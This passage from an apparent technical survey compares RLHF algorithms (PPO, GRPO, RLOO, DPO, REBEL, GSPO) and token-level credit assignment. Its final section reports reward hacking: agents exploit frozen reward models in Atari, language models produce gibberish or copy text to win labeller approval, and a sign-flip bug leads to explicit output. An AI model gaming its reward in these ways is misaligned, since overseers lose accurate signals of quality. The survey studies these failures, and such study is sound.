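| GRPO advantage | −1.07 | 0 | −0.53 | 1.60 |

The RLOO advantages are exactly 4/3 of those in the row below, so leaving a response out of its own baseline has the same effect as a slightly higher learning rate. Both methods also cancel any constant the reward model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt.

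Dividing by the spread makes a bigger difference. If the rewards were 2.00, 3.00, 2.50 and 4.50, each gap would be half as large, but the GRPO advantages would stay the same. They would also stay the same for 2.00, 2.02, 2.01 and 2.05, where the differences may just be errors in the reward model, while RLOO's advantages would be a hundred times smaller. Wei and colleagues found that the spread in their control tasks could vary by orders of magnitude between groups, so dividing by it could give too much weight to groups the model could learn little from. For those tasks, they mainly used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

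With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy problems more influence relative to medium ones. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the division roughly quadruples them. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

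Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so they leave credit assignment between tokens unsolved, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, simplified RLHF further. Their method, DPO, needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π* = ρe^{r/β}/Z(x), where ρ is the reference model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

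$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula like any other constant for that prompt. If people preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, the probability of that choice is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\rho(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)}{\rho(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

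where σ(z) now means 1/(1 + e^−z). DPO puts the policy being trained in place of π* and adjusts it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The earlier example with three responses shows why this works. With β = 1, the best policy lowered the probability of response A (reward 0) from 0.70 to 0.40 and raised that of response C (reward 2) from 0.05 to 0.21. The log of the ratio of new to old probability is about −0.56 for A and 1.44 for C. These logs differ by 2, which is also the difference in reward. We can therefore infer a policy's implied rewards from how far it has moved each response's probability away from the reference model's.

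Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers the probability of the rejected one. The update is larger when the implied rewards rank the pair wrongly. Without this weighting, the model could start producing bad text. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and responding in single-turn dialogue.

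### What DPO gives up

PPO and RLOO keep sampling new responses. The reward model scores these responses, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. DPO's loss depends only on the responses in its dataset, so it does not directly limit the probability of other responses.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain a single comparison, in which the first response beat the second. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two responses, so it is as low as possible whenever the second has a probability of zero. A policy that assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, even though the reference model would never write the third. PPO's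 KL penalty rules this policy out.

A reference probability of exactly zero is an extreme case, but Xu and colleagues saw a milder version in an experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the data. PPO can have the same problem, because a reward model can also misjudge unfamiliar responses. But PPO generates and scores such responses during training, and the KL penalty applies to them.

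It is possible to use DPO's algebra and still sample new responses. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fit the policy to the difference in reward between two responses, y and y′, by minimising

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)}\right] - [r(x, y) - r(x, y')]\right)^2.$$

Here π_old is the policy before the update and η sets the size of the step. If the rewards are 6 and 2 and η is 0.1, the term in the first square brackets should equal 0.4. The odds of the better response relative to the worse one should therefore rise by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5.

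REBEL has no critic or clipping, and unlike DPO, it uses the size of the reward gap as well as its sign. Gao and colleagues point out that clipping can't guarantee the new policy stays close to the old one, since it only removes the incentive to push an individual sample further. They report that REBEL beat PPO, DPO, REINFORCE and RLOO on the TL;DR summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

### When well-tuned PPO wins

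On HH dialogues with Llama 2 7B, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. Ahmadian and colleagues had found DPO far ahead of PPO on the same dataset with a similar model, so the new result strengthens the suspicion that Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO baseline was weak. Xu and colleagues didn't test RLOO or plain REINFORCE, so we can't conclude from their results whether good PPO beats RLOO.

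"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" identified three changes that help PPO: larger batches, rescaling the advantages in each batch to a common spread, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. These changes had a large effect in programming but barely affected dialogue. Before reinforcement learning, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6 per cent of introductory programming problems within five attempts. Its success rate fell to 18.0 per cent with basic PPO and a batch size of 64, but reached 44.4 per cent with all three changes. Small batches are unlikely to explain PPO's poor results in the Llama runs by Ahmadian and colleagues, who used batches of 2,048.

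The biggest gap between PPO and DPO was on competitive programming problems. The model could submit 10 programs per problem, chosen from 1,000 attempts, and it solved 15.2 per cent of the problems before reinforcement learning. PPO raised this to 22.4 per cent. DPO reduced it to zero and produced many meaningless fragments of code, and repeated rounds of DPO reached only 3.2 per cent. The rewards came from running the programs, so this is evidence about learning from reliable scores, not from human preferences. But with a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly worse than supervised training alone on the easier programming benchmark.

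In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used DPO and PPO to train a model to put safety before helpfulness. Only 55.4 per cent of the DPO model's responses were safe, against 99.5 per cent for PPO. The starting model had been trained on a different dataset from the one used for the comparisons, so the responses in the comparisons were unlike its own. Fine-tuning it on safe responses from the comparison data before DPO raised the figure to 71.8 per cent. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, with preferences from a reward model, raised it to 99.9 per cent, although the responses were still less helpful than PPO's. A large part of DPO's problem was therefore that it had been trained on responses unlike the model's own.

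### Why new responses matter

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated this factor by using the same loss, a close relative of DPO's, for offline and online training. Offline training used a fixed set of responses, while online training used responses from the current policy. The online preferences came from a model trained on the same original comparisons, so online training had no extra human feedback.

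Online training still outperformed offline training on all four datasets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. It gave better responses at the same KL divergence from the starting model and reached higher peak performance. The setup gave offline training an advantage, because the researchers pooled its results from many settings but used only one setting for online training.

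Differences in the range and quality of responses in the dataset didn't convincingly explain the gap, and larger policies didn't close it. Offline policies were better at identifying which of two responses people would prefer, but worse at writing good responses. Offline data did help when it resembled the starting policy's own responses.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with GRPO and varied how often DPO got new responses from the latest policy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on maths, where a program checked the answers, and separately on user requests, where a reward model scored the responses.

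| Training method | Maths accuracy, Math500 (%) | Win rate on user requests, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, fixed responses | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, generating model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, generating model updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Training on new responses made far more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. In maths, training still reached 58.9 per cent when the generating model was updated only once every 100 steps. DPO's lead over GRPO on user requests is less certain, because GRPO scored higher on another benchmark when GPT-4o was the judge. *Humanline* (2025) summarises earlier studies that also found online training could reach better performance, though it needed more computing and was less stable. In those studies, online DPO closed most, but not all, of the gap with PPO.

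### One reward, many probability ratios

Methods that sample new responses often use each large batch for several updates, to save time. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. The standard correction, called *importance sampling*, weights each response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a response y of T tokens, the weight is

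$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}.$$

This product can become very large or very small in long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1 per cent more likely, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. If each becomes 1 per cent less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few responses with large weights would then dominate the batch.

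PPO and GRPO avoid this by giving each token its own ratio, which in this example is only 1.01 or 0.99. GRPO, though, computes one advantage for the whole response. A token's ratio doesn't reflect how the probability of the rest of the response has changed, even though the reward depends on the entire response.

Alibaba's Qwen team considers this a basic flaw. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the token ratios add noise that builds up over long responses and can make training collapse. Their alternative, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response:

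$$s = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it would be 1.01 in the first example. GSPO clips whole responses, with limits set at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. It excluded about a hundred times as many tokens from training as GRPO did, yet gave better results in maths and programming for the same amount of computing.

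The test used a *mixture-of-experts* model, which activates only some parts of its network (the "experts") for each token. After each update, about 10 per cent of the experts activated for a given response changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO trained properly only when the researchers forced the model to reuse its earlier choice of experts, while GSPO worked without this.

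GSPO's ratio doesn't fully correct for the change in policy either. Taking the root makes training more stable, but it turns a weight of 21,000 into 1.01. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment that kept GSPO's clipping but removed its weights. The learning curves mostly overlapped with GSPO's, so the benefit may come from the clipping. But *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that clipping a whole response throws away tokens whose probabilities have hardly changed, and that it can miss large local changes in a response whose average is acceptable.

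### When token ratios are good enough

Five months later, the Qwen team published a more favourable account of token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that the token-level objective approximates the sequence-level one when the policy has changed very little. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ, with δ close to zero, then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t.$$

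For four tokens with ratios of 1.01, 0.98, 1.02 and 1.00, the product is 1.0096 and the approximation gives 1.01. For 1,000 tokens that each have a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000 but the approximation gives 11. When the approximation is accurate, each token's contribution can be handled separately, and the gradient is the REINFORCE gradient with each token's term multiplied by its ratio.

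The approximation can fail even before the first update, because developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The researchers deliberately widened this gap by using lower numerical precision for generation. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on maths problems.

With one update per batch, REINFORCE with group baselines and a correction for this gap was the most stable method. Without the correction, training soon collapsed. Averaging the objective over a response's length, as the original GRPO does, kept training stable but gave worse results. With several updates per batch, training was stable only with both clipping and a fixed choice of experts.

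This helps to explain why Ahmadian and colleagues could remove clipping without harm, since their policy changed little between sampling a batch and finishing the updates on it. The later Qwen experiments clip individual tokens rather than whole responses, which the researchers say worked well enough. So the mismatch between token ratios and a sequence-level reward can be small if the policy stays close to the one that generated the responses.

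### What developers use now

In 2024, Xu and colleagues described ChatGPT and Claude as products of PPO. Developers who publish their methods have since moved largely to algorithms without a critic. Wei and colleagues trace the change among open-source developers to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO. The reasons they list are the memory a critic needs, the simpler code without one, and doubts about critics' accuracy.

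Several companies now have their own variants. The Qwen team used GSPO for the Qwen3 models current in mid-2025. *APPO* (2026) also lists DAPO, from ByteDance, and CISPO, which MiniMax developed for its M1 model. CISPO limits each token's ratio but still lets every token contribute to the update. These methods are best known for training on maths and code with checkable answers, so their use is weaker evidence of how companies train on human preferences. Lanchantin and colleagues described both DPO and GRPO as standard for preference training in 2025.

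Researchers could return to using critics because generating responses takes so much compute. When Wei and colleagues trained models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. But with 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO and needed 18 to 29 per cent less compute.

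## Can credit for individual tokens be recovered, and does it help?

Whole-response methods such as GRPO and RLOO reward a wrong date along with the rest of a good summary. This seems wasteful, because the person who compared the summaries may well have noticed the date and could have clicked on it. When that person only judges the whole text, reinforcement learning needs many more summaries to identify the error. Pretraining already teaches a model one token at a time. If people can point to the bad tokens, training could make those tokens less likely directly, with a horizon of 1.

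The usual reply is that some qualities belong only to the whole text. A summary can leave out the main point without containing a wrong token. Two paragraphs can each be fine and still contradict each other, and then the choice of which one to mark is arbitrary. Marking a date as wrong also doesn't give the model the right one.

### What people can mark

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. A small model answered questions from supplied passages, and paid workers marked where its answers contained irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases, or false or unverifiable statements. Missing information could only count against the answer as a whole.

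Even when an error had a location, two workers marking the same answer rarely agreed on where it began and ended, though they agreed fairly well on whether a given sentence contained one. The researchers therefore trained separate reward models to check phrases for relevance, sentences for accuracy and whole answers for completeness. A phrase or sentence scored +1 if it passed and −1 if it failed. PPO received this score, multiplied by a weight for that kind of error, as a reward at the last token of the phrase or sentence.

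The same workers also gave ordinary preferences between answers. In about six minutes, a worker could either compare four answers to a question or mark the errors in one. PPO with the detailed rewards made fewer errors of both marked kinds than PPO with ordinary preferences. In an overall comparison on 200 questions, workers preferred the answers from the model trained with detailed rewards in 30.5 per cent of cases and the other model's in 24.5 per cent, a difference of 12 answers that could easily be due to chance.

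Scoring smaller pieces of text may not explain the improvement. The ordinary reward model predicted only 57 per cent of the workers' preferences, while the model for completeness, which also scored whole answers, got 71 per cent of its comparisons right. Asking a narrower question may therefore have helped just as much.

The detailed rewards also changed the goal. In an ordinary comparison, the worker decides how to weigh an irrelevant phrase against a missing fact, but here the researchers had to choose the weights. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, less accurate and less complete.

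*Process supervision* applies the same idea to reasoning by giving feedback on each step of a solution. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this requires much more detailed human feedback.

### Moving reward without changing the goal

It is also possible to give tokens their own rewards and keep the original goal. The standard technique is *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every partial response, and adds the change in Φ to each token's reward:

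$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Suppose a response has three tokens and receives a score of 1. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.6 after the first token, 0.2 after the second and 0 at the end.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in potential | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

The potentials in the middle cancel because each one enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is 0 for every finished response, the remainder depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in 1999. It holds however bad the potential is, although a bad one can slow learning.

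For text, this suggests checking any scheme of token rewards by adding up the rewards for each response. If the total equals the original score, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt, the scheme can change how fast the policy learns but not which policy is best. The question-answering rewards fail this check, and adding another correct sentence can raise an answer's total.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward model. One version received a single score for the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. These rewards add up to the same score apart from a constant, so both versions had the same goal. The most toxic of four continuations per prompt had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single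 score and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Since the goal was the same, the sentence rewards must have made it easier to learn, though they required a call to the classifier after every sentence.

In PPO, shaping gives the critic a better starting point, so it wouldn't help if the critic already predicted the true values. With λ = 1, PPO adds up all rewards from a token onwards, and after shaping that sum is the final score minus the potential Φ at that point, so Φ is just a baseline. With a lower λ, a shaped run whose critic predicts 0 everywhere gives the same advantages as an unshaped run whose critic predicts Φ.

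### Spreading the score by attention

A reward model already computes weights that might show which tokens matter. Before the model outputs a score, its last layer combines information from all the tokens, using *attention weights* that determine how much each one contributes. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces *attention-based credit* (ABC), which divides the score among the tokens in proportion to these weights. If the score is 2 and three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, they receive 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. ABC needs no new labels and almost no extra computation.

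The paper includes a proof that ABC is potential-based shaping, but ABC doesn't fit the definition exactly. A potential can depend only on the text so far, while ABC uses the score and attention weights of the finished response. The rewards for each response still add up to its score, and the best policy is unchanged. However, PPO evaluates a token by the rewards from that token onwards, which leave out the part of the score that ABC has assigned to earlier tokens.

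This can mislead PPO. Suppose the score is spread evenly over the tokens and the policy has written nine. It can end the response with the tenth token for a score of 1, or continue to twenty tokens for a score of 0.5. If it ends, the tenth token receives a tenth of 1, or 0.1. If it continues, tokens 10 to 20 together receive eleven twentieths of 0.5, or 0.275. PPO would therefore push the policy towards the longer, worse response. A true potential avoids this because the rewards for earlier tokens don't depend on what comes later. Leaving part of the score at the end, as the researchers often did, reduces the problem.

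The experiments compared ABC with spreading the score evenly across the tokens and with ordinary PPO, which gives the whole score at the end. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task | ABC | Even spread | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Reddit summaries (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters) | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

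The difference on summaries is within the margin of error. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred ABC's responses to ordinary PPO's in 69 per cent of comparisons. But spreading the reward evenly across tokens, which uses no information about which tokens matter, achieved most of ABC's gain in reward there. Only the film-review results give good evidence that the attention weights themselves helped.

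When the researchers required reviews of at least 140 tokens, ordinary PPO often collapsed, while ABC and the even spread both stayed stable. I can't tell how much of this a better PPO setup would have prevented, because they didn't search extensively for better settings, and with the customary λ of 0.95, the final score has almost no direct weight 140 tokens earlier.

ABC also gives every token in a response a reward of the same sign. A wrong date that receives a lot of attention in an otherwise good summary gets a large positive reward, which is the mistake token-level credit should prevent.

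*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced attention with SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining a network's output. Both hide some tokens and measure how the score changes, so they can detect when a token lowered it. But the paper then converted the results into positive shares of the score, so a harmful token in a good response still earns a small reward.

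They tested nine ways of spreading the score, including attention alone and mixtures whose weights they tuned automatically. On a helpfulness dataset, all nine had higher win rates against the starting model than ordinary PPO did. On UltraFeedback, a broader set of requests, five did better than ordinary PPO and four did worse. The win rates were 57.6 per cent for ordinary PPO, 53.8 for SHAP alone and 64.8 for the best mixture. Because the results are so uneven, the win rate of the best of the nine probably overstates what to expect on a new task.

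### Reading credit from DPO

DPO offers a potential with a clearer meaning. The log ratio behind a response's implied reward splits into one term per token. *From r to Q* derives what each term means for the best policy under a KL penalty:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\rho(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

This is the shaping formula with V*, the best policy's value, as the potential. The log ratio is therefore the token's optimal advantage, and it can be negative for a token in an otherwise good response. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong date a probability of 0.20 and the best policy gives it 0.02. With β = 0.1, the date's credit is 0.1 × log(0.02/0.20), or about −0.23.

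But DPO learns only from comparisons of whole responses, and its loss depends only on the sum of the log ratios. If it fitted the true reward of every possible response, it would also have to split that reward correctly between tokens, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. With limited data, the split depends on how the network generalises from one response to another. The clip-based reward model for Atari relied on the same kind of generalisation to identify the decisive frames.

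The direct evidence that DPO divides credit correctly among tokens consists of a few examples. In one, the researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. A DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters singled out both errors and gave the other words about the same credit as before. The researchers call for a larger study.

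They also used the DPO model to search for better summaries, keeping several candidate texts at each step and extending the most probable ones. With five candidates, the win rate against human-preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15 per cent. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, so the token-level credit was useful for a small search but unreliable for a wider one.

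### Feeding the credit to PPO

*DPO Meets PPO* turns these log ratios into rewards for reinforcement learning. Its method, *Reinforced Token Optimization* (RTO), first trains a model with DPO. PPO then trains a new policy, which receives each token's log ratio as a reward, along with the usual KL penalty. At the end of each response, the policy also receives a score from an ordinary reward model, which helps keep responses from becoming extremely long or short.

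The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its win rates on two benchmarks of user requests, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard (corrected for style).

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| SimPO, a method similar to DPO | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO, reward at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, reward at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
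| RTO, all reward at the end | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO as pure shaping | 27.5 | 19.2 |

RTO changes the goal, because its total reward includes DPO's implied reward as well as the reward model's score. In the bottom row, the researchers subtracted the DPO total at the last token, so the rewards add up to the reward model's score alone. This makes it true potential-based shaping. It worked about as well as full RTO, so the benefit came mainly from the timing of the rewards, not from a better goal. This is the strongest evidence here that token-level credit can help PPO.

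RTO also matched PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data. *DPO Meets PPO* includes a proof of a much larger saving. Let A be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H the length of a response. In the proof, a learner that sees only whole-response rewards needs A^H samples to find the best response, because it has to try them all. A learner that sees token rewards needs at most

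$$A^{\min(\xi + 1,\, H)},$$

where ξ is a number such that some response has a probability of at least A^−ξ under an ideal policy. With 10 possible tokens, responses of 20 tokens and ξ = 3, the learner needs 10,000 samples instead of 10²⁰.

Token-level rewards let the learner rule out many responses at once. In the proof, each token's reward is the log of its probability under the ideal policy. These logs are never positive, so the running total can never rise. In the example, an opening with a probability below 0.001 can't lead to the best response, so the learner can discard every response that starts with it. If the learner sees only a response's total reward, it can't identify where the response went wrong and can discard only one response at a time.

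These assumptions make the gap far larger than it would be in practice. Anyone who had the ideal policy's exact token probabilities would hardly need to search for good responses. RTO has to estimate those probabilities from the same whole-response comparisons that train an ordinary reward model. The proof also leaves out generalisation between similar responses, which let Ziegler and colleagues succeed after sampling only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. So the theorem measures the value of perfect token rewards, not of DPO's estimates.

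### Token credit against whole-response methods

Ahmadian and colleagues found that REINFORCE and RLOO, which give all tokens the same credit, beat PPO. This is consistent with the results for RTO, because treating tokens as separate actions adds no information about which ones were good, whereas DPO's log ratios supply an estimate. But these experiments didn't compare ABC or RTO with RLOO. ABC and RTO both beat a version of PPO whose critic was learned from one score per response, and RLOO avoids that problem by having no critic. The gains from ABC and RTO may therefore come from fixing a problem that simpler methods don't have.

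Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, tested a token-level method without any extra feedback on tokens. Their algorithm, KLQ, represents the value of choosing a token as

$$Q(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\rho(a \mid s)} + V(s).$$

KLQ trains Q to match estimates of the return. The policy's probabilities are part of Q, so training Q also updates the policy without a separate rule. KLQ's updates are provably equivalent to those of a modified PPO. With a 1-billion-parameter model, KLQ reached about the same reward as PPO on dialogue and Reddit summaries. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every KL-penalty strength tested, but it judged only 32 prompts per setting. So a different token-level algorithm made little difference to the reward when responses were still scored only at the end.

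Dividing credit more finely can also do harm. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model's score is a noisy judgment of a whole response, and that dividing it among tokens can amplify the noise. The method first divides the score among sentences by replacing each sentence with variants and measuring how the score changes. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

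In tests with a 9-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini preferred this method to ordinary PPO by 53 per cent to 37, with the rest tied, and to ABC by about 52 to 38. At high learning rates, a version with only the token step was less stable early in training, as the researchers had predicted. But the full method beat the token-only version by only 49 to 42, compared with 55 to 35 against a sentence-only version. The token step therefore seems to have contributed more to the final quality, while the sentence step made training steadier.

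Two other tests from 2026 kept the algorithm fixed and changed only how it gave credit to tokens. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026), a model finds a document by writing out its identifier. Rewarding each token by how close the model stays to the correct identifier raised the share of searches that ranked the right document first from 39.1 to 39.6 per cent on one dataset and from 48.8 to 50.0 per cent on another. These gains are small, even though the correct identifier was available to show which tokens were wrong.

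*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) studies tasks where one response receives several rewards, such as a request with five to thirteen separate constraints. If every token receives the sum of all the advantages, most of its credit comes from constraints unrelated to it. Sending each reward only to the relevant tokens raised accuracy by 2.4 and 3.2 points on a test with constraints the models hadn't seen in training. On database queries, which had only three rewards, the gains were 1.3 and 1.6 points.

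## How do the failures differ between the two settings?

Better credit assignment helps a policy raise its predicted reward, but the reward model making the prediction can be wrong. In both settings, the typical failure is that predicted reward keeps rising while the policy's behaviour gets worse. New comparisons from labellers can often correct this. Other failures come from the labellers' own judgments, and more feedback of the same kind only reinforces them.

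### Exploiting a frozen reward model in Atari

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots forever. A simulated labeller made the comparisons, so human error did not cause this. The researchers attribute it to the agent's situations changing as it learns, which means that a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong agent misses the ball constantly and hardly ever wins a point, so the reward model probably learns little from its clips except that missing is bad.

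Ibarz and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained agents on nine Atari games with deep Q-learning, which learns the value of each action instead of using a policy gradient, and added demonstrations by an expert player. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although this reward model had learned from comparisons throughout training, not just at the start, the new agent never did significantly better than agents trained alongside their reward models. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed.

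Training the reward model on a skilled agent's play isn't enough, because a new agent explores differently and can find a loophole that the first one never tried. Some loopholes came from timing. The reward models tracked the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent could exploit a reward that arrived slightly early or late. A language model that gets one score per response can't exploit timing in this way.

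When feedback continued during training, labellers could penalise a loophole as soon as the agent began using it often. Performance still dropped temporarily in some of these runs, especially with noisy labels, but agents persistently exploited loopholes only when the reward model was frozen.

Continued feedback doesn't help when labellers reward the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout, human labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to surface for air because the penalty that replaced the episode endings was smaller than the reward for staying down to shoot more enemies. This failure depends on weighing a later loss against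 many small gains, so it has no close counterpart when a single response is scored.

### What changes when the policy changes

In a game, the agent's moves determine what it sees next. If it learns to return the ball, for example, it gets into long rallies that an untrained agent never reaches, and the reward model has to score both new actions and new situations. In the bandit setting, the prompts don't change as the policy learns, so only the responses can become unfamiliar to the reward model.

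That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Training pushes the policy towards responses that score well, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. A reward model that is accurate on average can therefore be badly wrong about the responses the policy writes after training.

### Gibberish, copying and a flipped sign

Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which keeps a language model near its starting point, and trained the model to continue passages from novels, with a classifier of product reviews as the reward. The model wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Two samples for the same prompt began with the same run of words, which is the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. The reward was exactly the classifier's score, so the model was succeeding at its task, but the score didn't measure whether the text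 made sense.

Their summarization models failed differently. After training on 60,000 human choices, the models copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and 98 per cent of the time on CNN/Daily Mail news articles. The researchers call them "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy. On Reddit, for example, the model copied the first three words of 28 per cent of all posts, but only 0.2 per cent of posts that opened with a word like "hi" or "so".

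Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of cases on Reddit and 84 per cent on news, and they liked a program that copies the first three sentences even more. Copying helps accuracy, since a sentence taken from the source is usually true. The researchers judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a supervised model that paraphrased. But they suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. Agreement rates are consistent with this. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two labellers agreed 46 per cent of the time and two researchers 61 per cent, but a labeller and a researcher agreed only 38 per cent of the time. The reward model seems to have learned the labellers' standard quite well, but that standard differed from the researchers'.

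The third failure was a coding error that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text labellers disliked most. With the reward alone reversed, the model would normally have drifted into nonsense. But the error reversed the KL penalty as well, and the model kept writing fluent English. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest giving every labeller a way to halt a run, like the cord that workers on a Toyota production line can pull. Better labels would have made this failure worse, because the reward model would have been a more accurate guide to what labellers disliked.

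### How quality rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues measured the decline with human judges. They trained a series of summarization policies against the same reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, so that each policy moved further from the supervised model. Labellers preferred the lightly optimized policies to the supervised model. With further optimization, the reward model kept predicting improvement while labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 to 18 for the paper's final models.

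Human judgments are too expensive to map this curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton simulated the labellers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

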